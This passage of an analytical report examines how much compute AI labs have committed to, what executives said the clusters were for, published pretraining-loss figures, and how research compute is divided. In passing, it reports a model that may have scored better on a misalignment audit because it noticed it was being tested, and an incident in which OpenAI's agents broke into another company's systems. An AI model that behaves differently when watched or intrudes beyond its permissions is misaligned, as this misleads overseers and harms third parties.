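| November 2025 | Fluidstack | data centers in Texas and New York, opening from 2026 | $50 billion |
| November 2025 | Microsoft and Nvidia | up to 1 GW | $30 billion |
| April 2026 | Google and Broadcom | several gigawatts of newer TPUs, from 2027 | not stated |
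| April 2026 | Amazon | up to 5 GW | over $100 billion |
| May to October 2026 | SpaceX | Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 | up to $120.5 billion |
| From about September 2026 | owners of leased data centers | not stated | $125.2 billion in rent over five years |

Fluidstack builds data centers for AI companies, and Broadcom helps Google design its TPUs. The last row covers Anthropic Direct, a program to reduce Anthropic's reliance on the big cloud companies, which also compete with it. Partners will find the land and power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic will lease the computing capacity from them.

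Forlini reports commitments of $542 billion to $567 billion for computing and infrastructure. Adding the SpaceX agreements and the Anthropic Direct leases brings the total to about $800 billion, which matches the figure Mowshowitz took from the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). By November the total had grown to $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to an amended filing described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

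Anthropic's suppliers are taking on part of this financial risk. InterCapital, an investment firm, reports that Amazon committed to invest another $25 billion in Anthropic as part of the April deal. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts Anthropic's commitment to Amazon's cloud at more than $100 billion, so Amazon could fund about a quarter of the purchases. Google and Microsoft have also invested heavily in Anthropic, and Forlini writes that Broadcom may provide up to $42 billion in financing. Supplier funding makes it easier for a lab to order more capacity than it's sure to need.

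Still, Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's obligations are long while its customers are free to leave. A company would normally accept this mismatch only if it expected demand to keep growing quickly.

### How much customers can explain

InterCapital puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $1 billion at the end of 2024, $9 billion a year later and $47 billion in late May 2026. Another ninefold rise in 2026 would have brought it to about $80 billion by the end of the year. Anthropic could therefore have justified the October 2025 agreement by extrapolating its revenue growth alone.

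Its actual results came fairly close to that line. Forlini reports second-quarter 2026 revenue of $11.6 billion and compute spending of $5.6 billion, or 48 cents per dollar of revenue. Mowshowitz puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or $67 billion annualized.

EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion in commitments falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, about three times the second quarter's annualized spending. If compute keeps costing 48 cents per dollar of revenue, Anthropic would need about $146 billion in revenue to spend that much. It would reach that if its sales grew by about a third each quarter, which is slower than the 45% growth in the third quarter. Customer demand could therefore plausibly account for all the capacity due in the next year. This calculation is weak evidence about later years, and Anthropic will probably buy more capacity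 than it has already signed for.

Revenue also understates demand when chips are scarce. Anthropic was already rationing subscribers' usage by the spring of 2026, so it could have used more chips just to serve them. But research contributed to the shortage too, since the chips Anthropic assigned to it couldn't serve subscribers.

Forlini reports $5.6 billion for compute without dividing it between training and serving. If we assume that serving cost Anthropic 25 to 40 cents per dollar of revenue, it took $2.9 billion to $4.6 billion, or about half to four-fifths of the total. Research compute would then have cost between $1 billion and $2.7 billion in one quarter.

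Serving and training also depend on each other, because customers leave for better models. Mowshowitz attributes the slower third quarter partly to users' dislike of several Claude Opus models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Based on the prospectus, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's central plan is to use AI to speed up its own AI research, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if that plan fails. The plan would need a great deal of compute for experiments and for running models internally, even if Anthropic served no customers.

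### The size of Anthropic's training runs

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including models that advanced the frontier, with less than 1e26 FLOP. Many used considerably less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that outsiders had generally assumed much more. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong discussion.

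Karpathy estimated that GPT-4.5 had used about twice that limit almost two years earlier. Two Ironwood pods, about 2% of the chips in the October agreement, could complete 1e26 FLOP of pretraining in 90 days. At $2 per H100-hour and 30% utilization, the run would cost about $190 million, or 3% of Anthropic's compute bill for one quarter. If half the FLOP went to RL at 10% utilization, the cost would double but still be a small part of the bill.

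Anthropic had a reason to publicize the number. Laws in California and New York set the threshold for their strictest rules at 1e26 FLOP, and the company has argued since June for a threshold of 1e25. Its argument is stronger if its own frontier models fall below 1e26. But a false statement would be reckless for a company about to go public, so the number is probably right.

McCandlish's "most" allows for larger runs. The most likely exceptions are Anthropic's largest models, the Mythos class, which includes Fable, the line it sells to general customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, reports a "striking leap" in benchmark scores over earlier models. In a comment on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov considers 3e26 FLOP for Fable 5, about 1.5 times GPT-4.5's compute. Nesov thinks the smaller Opus 4 models may have had about 450 billion active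 parameters and used about 25,000 H100s' worth of compute.

These are educated guesses, which Nesov works out from prices, hardware and assumed profit margins. Before McCandlish's disclosure, Nesov had guessed twice as many chips and 650 billion active parameters for Opus, and the revision shows how easily outside estimates can run too high. Mythos Preview may also have stayed under 1e26, since McCandlish's description includes models that advanced the frontier.

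### Perplexity as a measure of pretraining

Benchmarks can't separate the gains from a larger base model from those of RL. Perplexity can, because a lab measures it on the base model before RL begins. It describes how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

perplexity = e raised to the power of the loss

A model that always gives the correct next token a 25% chance has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, meaning it is as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely answers. Lower is better for both. Pretraining adjusts the model to reduce this loss, so loss is the most direct measure of its progress.

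Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI's abilities come mainly from training a predictor on a very large body of data, and that other methods mostly harness the result. He published OpenAI's loss figures in November and proposed that labs use them to set shared limits. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied two weeks later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, releasing Anthropic's own figures, which go back to its first model. The table gives 机器之心's reading of the charts. The last column is Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks.

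| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
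| Fable 5.2 | Fall 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Loss also measures how well a model can compress text. A drop from 0.279 to 0.250 means that Mythos Preview could compress the same test text into about 10% less space than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the newest unreleased model could compress it into 19% less. Anthropic's pretraining improved after GPT-4.5 had persuaded many people that pretraining was finished.

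机器之心 describes the loss curve as getting much steeper in 2026, but that is clear only if unreleased models are included. Among released models, loss fell by about 0.002 a month both from Claude 1 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview, then by 0.002 to 0.003 a month from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2. With the unreleased November model included, loss has fallen by nearly 0.004 a month since April, but Anthropic may also have had better unreleased models in earlier years.

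Loss can fall because a lab used more compute, found better data or improved its methods, and you can't tell which from the curve alone. One clue is that Opus 5.5 has a smaller base model than Fable 5.2, yet its loss in September was already lower than Fable 5's in June. According to 机器之心, Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms and thinks a lab might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 1e26 FLOP in one run. This is a belief in pretraining returns that doesn't depend on gigawatt-scale runs.

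### Kaplan's cautions

Kaplan's main reservation is that loss misses what RL adds. 机器之心 gives the comparison that Kaplan drew from OpenAI's own figures.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o on almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had the best base model of the four and scored below both reasoning models. The same figures are good evidence against the claim that pretraining had stopped working in 2025, since GPT-4.5's loss was 3% lower than GPT-4o's and it beat GPT-4o by ten points.

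Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how fast open-weight reasoning models improved over time when their base models were equally good. They improved at about 52% of the speed of the best open models (plausible range 35% to 75%). By that measure, a little under half of the progress was associated with better base models. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed labs such as Anthropic.

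Kaplan also warns that labs could easily make loss look worse if laws or agreements set limits on it. A lab could change how it lowers the learning rate near the end of a run, or train partly on another objective, without hurting the finished product. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the lab would lose almost nothing. This is less of a concern for figures that Anthropic collected before anyone proposed a limit.

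Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that the two companies' numbers can't be compared because each lab tests on its own data in its own units. Even one lab's curve can mislead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. Toby Ord suspected that the shape of OpenAI's curve was a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubted that, though OpenAI admits that it tested on only a small amount of text.

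With that warning, OpenAI's curve is nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, apart from GPT-4.5, and starts falling with GPT-5.3 in early 2026. GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5. The independent evaluator METR calculated that OpenAI's loss has fallen 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, while its capability scores haven't sped up nearly as much, according to 机器之心. Both labs therefore returned to improving their base models at about the same time, and both gained fewer benchmark points than one would expect from the loss figures.

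### Larger models at a lab short of chips

Customer demand probably explains more of Anthropic's capacity than of any other lab's in this comparison. Its sales grew faster than its supply of chips, its announcement put customers ahead of training, and the training runs it has described would use only a small fraction of a gigawatt site. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, but the uses he cites are experiments, synthetic data and RL.

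Anthropic nevertheless has reasons to keep enlarging its base models, including a possible improvement in alignment. It ran an automated audit of misaligned behavior, in which lower scores are better, on four models that had gone through the same later training. Scores fell as the base model grew, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan's explanation is that a stronger base model draws broader lessons from alignment training, while heavy RL can magnify any flaw in the tasks. The evidence is preliminary, as Kaplan acknowledges, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best at noticing tests and may have behaved better for that reason.

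In late November Anthropic postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Postponing the run for safety makes sense only if the company expects the model to be considerably more capable. Anthropic probably lost little in the meantime, since it could use the chips to serve customers.

Nesov guesses that this run will take about 1.5e27 FLOP, 15 times the limit that most of the year's Claude models stayed under. If that's right, Anthropic is preparing a very large increase in pretraining, regardless of what Kaplan thinks a lab could achieve without one. The run would use about 280,000 Ironwood TPUs for 90 days, leaving more than 700,000 TPUs from the October 2025 agreement alone for other work.

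## What executives said the clusters were for

Anthropic gave figures to support its account of its computing needs. For most of the other clusters, outsiders have to rely on what executives said in interviews, speeches and posts. In the table, "training" means the speaker didn't specify pretraining or RL.

| Date | Speaker | Audience | Reason given | Uses named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Amodei, Anthropic | essay readers | RL budgets heading for billions | RL |
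| July 2025 | Zuckerberg, Meta | the public | "superintelligence" | none |
| July 2025 | Musk, xAI | followers on X | training Grok | training |
| September 2025 | Altman, OpenAI | reporters and politicians | demand for ChatGPT | customers |
| September 2025 | Altman | blog readers | running and improving models | training, customers |
| October 2025 | Altman | business readers | demand, and better models to come | customers |
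| November 2025 | Brockman, OpenAI | business readers | bigger models keep improving, and compute brings revenue | pretraining (implied), customers |
| November 2025 | Nadella, Microsoft | technology podcast | a fleet for any use | training, synthetic data, customers |
| December 2025 | Altman | technology podcast | training now, paid for by serving later | training, customers |
| February 2026 | Amodei | technology podcast | gains from pretraining and RL | pretraining, RL, customers |
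| March 2026 | Altman | infrastructure investors | the best model in the world | training |
| By April 2026 | Brockman | technology podcast | too little compute for two main products | pretraining, RL, automated research, customers |
| July 2026 | Sarah Friar, OpenAI | customers and investors | credible demand | customers |
| September 2026 | Huang, Nvidia | the public | Astra, with more chips coming | training |
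| September 2026 | Brockman | business readers | large runs, safety and inference | training, customers |

Ten of these 15 statements mention customers, and only three mention pretraining. The selection is small, so the counts are a rough guide. Amodei and Brockman discussed pretraining in 2026 after podcast hosts asked them how models improve, while executives who chose their own topic mostly talked about demand or just "training".

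### Different reasons for different audiences

In September 2025, OpenAI gave different reasons to different audiences. On September 23, Altman told reporters at the half-built Abilene site that even all the planned sites together could not meet the demand for ChatGPT (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI plans to build 5 giant U.S. 'Stargate' datacenters*). Senator Ted Cruz, who had joined the tour with local politicians, talked about beating China. OpenAI (2025) made a similar case in an infrastructure paper for the US government, noting that China was building 33 nuclear reactors and the United States none.

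In his blog post *Abundant Intelligence*, Altman wrote that OpenAI needed compute both to run its models and to keep improving them. He said that with ten gigawatts, AI might cure cancer or tutor every student on earth, and that a shortage would force a choice between the two. He wanted a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week, or 52 gigawatts a year. In Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei*, Amodei estimated that the whole industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts that year, so Altman was describing an ambition more than a plan.

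Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote in *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that the company aims to deploy capacity "against credible demand". It judges projects by user growth, enterprise commitments, revenue and progress in its models, among other things.

Companies don't always talk to investors about customers, though. Altman told an infrastructure conference in March 2026 about the model OpenAI was training, and SpaceX, in its prospectus, promised a step change from larger models. Companies may stress whatever their investors doubt most. OpenAI had to show that someone would pay for its enormous commitments, while SpaceX had rental income but its models trailed its rivals'.

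Executives were also addressing possible recruits. Zuckerberg said in July 2025 that Meta would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers to create "superintelligence", a goal that doesn't specify how the chips would be used. Meta was then trying to hire researchers from its rivals, and the promise of vast computing power probably helped.

The reasons executives gave also changed over time. In 2025, executives other than OpenAI's Mark Chen and Greg Brockman seldom defended pretraining in public. Executives in general brought it up more readily in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic had new base models to sell. By September 2026, Brockman was also stressing how much compute went into safety, after an interviewer pressed him about an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

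### Altman's "company scale bet"

Altman gave his fullest explanation in October 2025, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*. OpenAI had just signed a series of infrastructure deals that the Financial Times valued at about a trillion dollars. Altman said he spent most of his time on infrastructure because it was "brutally difficult" to have enough for the demand OpenAI already had.

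Altman also said that he had never been more optimistic about OpenAI's research, and that this was why the company was making such big bets to get its product infrastructure ready. By this account, OpenAI was buying chips largely to serve the better models it expected to have. Altman didn't name pretraining or RL as a reason for the deals, and his optimism could have come from expecting progress from both or from RL alone.

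Altman had a reason to sound confident whatever he believed, because suppliers won't add capacity for customers who might never appear. He told Stratechery that power plants, buildings, chip factories and customer demand all had to arrive together, and that he wanted TSMC, which makes chips for both Nvidia and AMD, to build more capacity. Brockman was open about the tactic. According to *Meet the power broker of the AI age* (Goldman, 2025), he told developers that OpenAI was "very loudly" trying to alert the market to coming demand, and that he would love not to have to build power supplies himself.

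Altman was asked whether spending too little was the worst thing OpenAI could do, and he said he didn't know. He called the buildout a "company scale bet" and said OpenAI would find out whether it was the right decision. He also described himself as an investor by training, used to allocating capital where growth can be exponential. Such investors accept bets that will probably fail if the possible gain is large enough, so the size of the bet doesn't show how likely he thought it was to succeed.

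### Brockman and the end of Sora

Brockman made the clearest public case for bigger models in 2025. He told Goldman in November that there was "no bend in the scaling laws", meaning that larger models kept improving as predictably as before. He also said that ten times the compute would bring in nearly ten times the revenue. He lost nothing by making either claim, and both helped justify the spending he was in charge of.

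By April 2026 OpenAI had shut down Sora, its video generator. Brockman told Kantrowitz that the company didn't have enough compute even for its two top priorities, a personal assistant and an agent that could carry out hard tasks. Sora used a different kind of model from the GPT series, and OpenAI didn't have the resources to develop both for these uses. It kept image generation, which runs on the GPT design, and continued research on Sora for robotics.

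OpenAI's decision to drop Sora is stronger evidence of a shortage than executives' statements about one, especially since Sora had been a hit the previous fall. But OpenAI may not have lost much by dropping it. Altman had told Stratechery in October that no advertising model could cover the cost of people making joke videos for three friends. The decision is also better evidence of customer demand than of belief in pretraining, since both of the priorities that Brockman named were products.

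Brockman told Kantrowitz that in December 2025 new models had gone from doing about 20% of a person's tasks to about 80%, and he credited much of the gain to better base models. He also planned an automated AI researcher, which would take over much of the work of OpenAI's scientists and use more compute inside the lab.

OpenAI's prices are harder to reconcile with the shortage. In July 2026 it cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and of the more expensive GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%. Friar reported efficiency gains of 15% to 20%, which could explain the Terra cut but not the Luna one. A company that can't serve its existing customers doesn't usually cut prices to attract more. Luna may need few chips to run, or rivals may have forced the cut. Still, in September Brockman again told Stratechery that OpenAI was badly short of compute.

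### Musk's chips "for training"

In a post that TweakTown quotes and LatestLY dates to July 22, 2025, Musk said the first 550,000 chips for Colossus 2 would be for training, like the 230,000 already running at Colossus 1. He said the new chips would start going online "in a few weeks".

By June 2026, within a year of the post, a rival, Anthropic, had leased about 325,000 of the roughly 670,000 chips running at the two sites, mostly for inference. Musk had assigned all of these chips to training.

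Musk may have been right that the chips were being used for training when he wrote that, since xAI was then paying cloud companies to handle inference. But "training" included RL, which took about half of Grok 4's training compute. And how chips are used now is poor evidence of how they will be used a year later.

In 2025, Musk also set a goal of 50 million H100-equivalents within five years, about 45 times as many as Colossus 2 had in June 2026. He can't have known then what mix of work so many chips would do.

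### Nadella's fleet for any use

Nadella thought it was a mistake to build for one purpose. In November 2025 he explained to Dwarkesh Patel and SemiAnalysis's Dylan Patel why Microsoft had given up some data center sites in the second half of 2024. Google, Meta, Amazon and Oracle took some of them. SemiAnalysis had expected Microsoft to have 12 to 13 gigawatts by 2028, but lowered its forecast to about 9.5.

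Nadella said Microsoft had been multiplying OpenAI's training capacity by ten every 18 months and wanted to keep doing so, but it also had to serve the finished models around the world, because that paid for the next round. Some of the serving capacity had to be in Europe because of rules on where companies may process data. He also said Microsoft didn't want to depend on a single customer or fill its buildings with one generation of Nvidia chips, because the next generation would need very different power and cooling and the old chips would take four or five years to pay off.

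Nadella also worried that if a lab designed its network around one type of model, the network might not suit a better type found later. An owner who takes this risk seriously will pay for flexibility even while expecting bigger training runs. Nadella did expect research compute to keep growing, perhaps tenfold every 16 months to two years. He wanted to budget for it as research and development, and to let demand determine the rest.

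Nadella's account carries some weight because the pause was costly. Dylan Patel said Oracle, then a fifth of Microsoft's size in this business, would overtake it by the end of 2027. But Nadella also had reason to present a setback as a strategy. Ontiveros and colleagues call the pause a "fumble" and describe 2025 as the year OpenAI diversified away from Microsoft. Both accounts could be right, since Microsoft may have preferred a broader business partly because it was losing its biggest customer.

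### Amodei on who decides

Amodei made the most explicit statement about pretraining, telling Patel that it was "continuing to give us gains". He said RL was showing the same pattern, with performance rising steadily each time compute was multiplied, but he expected labs to limit their spending on each.

Amodei used made-up round numbers to explain why a lab might not spend more on research compute. Suppose a lab spends $100 billion a year on compute, half for serving customers and half for research, and customers pay it $150 billion, leaving a profit of $50 billion. Moving another $20 billion into research would let it train a model about 1.4 times as large. Because gains follow the logarithm of compute, that would bring only about a seventh of the gain from a tenfold increase. Amodei thought the money might do more good in serving customers or hiring engineers.

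In this account, a lab has to choose its total compute a year or two ahead, before it knows how many customers it will have. If fewer come than expected, the spare chips go to research, and if more come, research gets fewer chips than planned. When executives say a cluster is for customers, they are therefore partly forecasting demand, and the cluster could end up being used mostly for research.

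"Demand" is also ambiguous, because a lab controls some of it. The lab decides how large a model to offer, how long the model thinks and how much people can use without paying. Its own staff also use its models. Friar wrote that agents working through OpenAI's Codex tool produced 99.8% of the tokens that staff generated each week. That percentage doesn't measure how much compute the staff used, but agents typically generate far more text than a chatbot does.

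Amodei also said that if Anthropic bought a trillion dollars of compute on the assumption that revenue would keep growing tenfold a year, and that growth came a year late, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. Ma (2026) put the warning in the headline of *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*. Few chief executives volunteer such a risk, so the remark deserves more weight than a boast. But it also made Anthropic look prudent next to its rivals, some of whom Amodei suspected of not having "written down the spreadsheet".

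By November, however, Anthropic's commitments had reached $900.9 billion. Amodei had told Patel that being responsible meant planning carefully, whatever the amount, and Anthropic's sales had grown very fast since. Even so, anyone who took the February interview as a forecast of Anthropic's spending would have been badly wrong.

### The bubble question

Critics of the spending doubted both the forecasts and the financing. By November 2025 OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion to compute, more than 100 times its reported annual revenue of $13 billion. Nadella told Patel that independent labs have to "put some numbers out there" to raise money, though he thought it was good that someone was taking the risk. By contrast, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had consistently beaten their revenue projections and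 suggests that they set them low on purpose. Whether the projections are too high or too low, they are poor evidence of what the labs privately expect.

In September 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would install Nvidia systems drawing up to ten gigawatts. Nvidia also reportedly discussed guaranteeing loans for OpenAI's data centers. AMD agreed to supply OpenAI with six gigawatts of chips and gave it the option to buy up to 10% of AMD's shares. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told NBC that such deals between related parties were the unhealthy part of the AI business and could artificially prop up valuations.

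As with Anthropic's suppliers, such funding makes the size of an order weaker evidence of the lab's own confidence. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, Nvidia's ten gigawatts would cost about $380 billion, so its $100 billion would cover roughly a quarter and OpenAI would still owe the rest. OpenAI's deal with Oracle alone was worth more than $300 billion over five years, an average of more than $60 billion a year, which is over four times OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

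Altman replied that revenue would pay for it. He told reporters in Abilene that the Nvidia deal let OpenAI pay for chips over the months in which customers used them, instead of up front. He expected "booms and busts" but was confident about growth over the longer period OpenAI had to plan for.

In a December interview with Kantrowitz (2025), *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win*, Altman blamed OpenAI's losses on the rapid growth of its training, according to a summary by Longport, an investment app. He said inference would take up a growing share of the company's chips and eventually cover the cost of training. This explanation was convenient because it made the losses look temporary. It also implies that Altman expected training's share of OpenAI's clusters to shrink, even as the company kept spending more on it.

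## How labs divided their compute

Labs' spending is better evidence of their beliefs about pretraining returns than their executives' statements, though no lab has published a full breakdown of its compute. The best-documented case is OpenAI's 2024 compute spending, which totaled about $7 billion. About $2 billion went to inference and the other $5 billion to research, and final training runs took a tenth of the research budget.

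### OpenAI in 2024

Epoch AI worked from press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown investors in September 2024. The documents reportedly listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, so it counted $2 billion of research spending in 2024. It then combined research with training because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates the two. The total is $5 billion, or $6 billion if OpenAI spread the research cost over three years.

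To estimate the cost of final runs, Epoch AI looked at models that OpenAI released or announced up to March 2025, since a lab pays for a run some months before the public sees the result. GPT-4.5 dominates the total. Taking the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for its chips, days and hourly price gives:

63,000 H100s × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.10 ≈ $390 million

That leaves about $110 million of the $500 million for everything else, including GPT-4o, Sora Turbo and the first reasoning models. The estimate therefore depends heavily on one run. If all three inputs are at the low end of their ranges, GPT-4.5 cost $130 million and final runs took about 5% of research compute, while at the high end those figures rise to $1.2 billion and about 26%. Neither extreme is likely, because all three inputs would have to be off in the same direction.

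The investor documents also relied on projections for the last quarter of 2024, but OpenAI's audited accounts have since given them some support. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reported that in 2024 OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development and $2.65 billion on cost of revenue, which is mostly the cost of serving users. Both are somewhat higher than Epoch AI's compute figures, as expected, because they also include staff and other expenses.

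### Two labs that were catching up

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI developers, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on research compute. Denain and Wu compared those figures with the estimated cost of the models each company had released.

| Lab | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
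| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

A lab that is catching up should need fewer experiments than a frontier lab, which has to test many plausible ideas to find out which ones work at scale. Followers can read the frontier lab's papers, hear rumors, study how its finished models behave or train on their answers. Even knowing that something is possible saves them some dead ends. Training on another model's answers is the most direct method, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to do this.

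MiniMax's higher share fits the catch-up explanation, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also depends on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, but that figure is too low because Denain and Wu couldn't remove those models' experiments from the research total. Z.ai's figure may be slightly too high because its disclosure covers rented compute but not hardware it owns. Data from three labs with errors this large can't confirm the catch-up explanation, but they make it unlikely that OpenAI's 10% was a fluke.

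These figures are all shares of spending. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If final runs took 10% of spending at 30% utilization and everything else ran at 15%, final runs would perform about 18% of the FLOP. Spending is the better measure here because a lab deciding how many chips to order has to count all the hours it will need them, however efficiently it uses them.

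### Research and inference since 2025

OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 and then 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this to chips by assuming that OpenAI's additions matched the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. That gives about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's cloud spending came to 1.64 million.

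Sources disagree about how OpenAI divided this capacity. Epoch AI describes the 2025 split between research and inference as roughly even. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts the cost of inference at $8.4 billion that year, about half of the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute. But Zitron reported that OpenAI paid Microsoft, then its main supplier, $10.59 billion for research and development and $6.05 billion for cost of revenue, which would put research at 64% of the two combined. Those payments may include things other than compute. OpenAI's total payments to Microsoft were $17.2 billion, more than its whole reported cloud bill, so the two totals can't cover quite the same spending.

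Brockman gave the $50 billion budget for 2026 in court, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). Sacra cites a projection of $14.1 billion for inference, which would leave 72% for research. The inference projection looks low. OpenAI expects about $36 billion in revenue this year, and if its gross margin stayed at the 33% that Sacra reports, serving customers would cost about $24 billion, nearly half the budget.

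| Basis | Research | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, investor documents | about 70% | about 30% |
| 2025, payments to Microsoft | 64% | 36% |
| 2025, total cloud bill and inference cost | 48% | 52% |
| 2026, budget and projected inference cost | 72% | 28% |
| 2026, budget and a 33% gross margin | 52% | 48% |
| Planned Nvidia Rubin capacity | 40% | 60% |

The last row comes from OpenAI, which said its expanded partnership with Nvidia would include 3 gigawatts dedicated to inference and 2 for training. The deal covers only part of OpenAI's future capacity, but it fits Altman's prediction that inference would take a growing share. Anthropic was at a similar point in 2025, when Epoch AI estimates that research took about 60% of its compute spending.

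OpenAI's budget has kept growing. In *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, Stan (2026) reported that a July presentation put compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, up from a target of around $600 billion in February. Part of the increase may come from counting infrastructure as well as compute. The Information reported in *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) that spending accelerated sharply in the second half of 2026, so even Brockman's $50 billion figure may be too low.

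### What one very large run would take

A pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP would be about five times the size of GPT-4.5's, by Karpathy's figure. At 30% utilization it needs:

1e27 ÷ (9.89e14 × 0.30 × 3,600) ≈ 940 million H100-hours

The run would have taken about 12% of the compute OpenAI had in 2025, if its fleet grew at a steady rate that year. The fleet started the year at about 386,000 H100-equivalents and ended it at 1.74 million, so at a steady growth rate it averaged about 900,000. The year-end fleet could supply about 15.2 billion H100-hours in a full year (1.74 million × 8,760 hours), and the run would take about 6% of that.

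| Utilization | H100-equivalents needed for 90 days | Share of the end-2025 fleet while running | Share of that fleet's full year | Share of OpenAI's actual 2025 compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 870,000 | 50% | 12% | 24% |
| 30% | 430,000 | 25% | 6% | 12% |
| 50% | 260,000 | 15% | 4% | 7% |

Calculating by cost gives nearly the same result. At $2 an hour, the run costs $1.9 billion, or 11% of OpenAI's 2025 cloud bill and 4% of its 2026 budget. Rental prices have risen by about 30% in 2026, according to Epoch AI, which would raise the 2026 share to about 5%. GPT-6 Astra would have taken about 2% of the 2026 budget if its 100,000 chips spent 90 days on pretraining.

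At the start of 2025, the same run would have needed more chips than OpenAI had, unless its engineers got well above 30% utilization. A year later, it would have occupied a quarter of OpenAI's chips. You's explanation for the missing giant models, that labs couldn't spare the chips, therefore looks right for early 2025 but much weaker for 2026. SpaceXAI, by contrast, had only about 615,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and a 1e27 run would have occupied 70% of them for three months.

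The gap between a quarter of the fleet and 6% of the year also affects how to interpret the size of a data center. A lab sizes its largest coherent cluster for the few months when one job needs it, and runs other work on it for the rest of the year. Pretraining could therefore determine how big a single site must be while using only a small part of the site's time.

### Which experiments count as pretraining

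The 10% figure for final runs leaves out the small-scale tests, failed runs and unreleased models that go into developing a base model. For example, a count of released models would miss Behemoth's pretraining run, which Meta paid for because it believed the run would be worthwhile.

Work can reasonably be counted as pretraining if the lab would not have done it without plans to pretrain another base model. By this test, the series of small models behind Meta's new scaling law counts, as do Behemoth and generating text for a later pretraining run. RL experiments, safety tests and the work of researchers' coding agents do not. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Research on making training more efficient is harder to classify, since a lab can use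 the results to train a better model or a cheaper one.

Nobody outside the labs knows how much research compute would pass this test. The table shows how much depends on the answer, assuming that final runs take 10% of research compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024.

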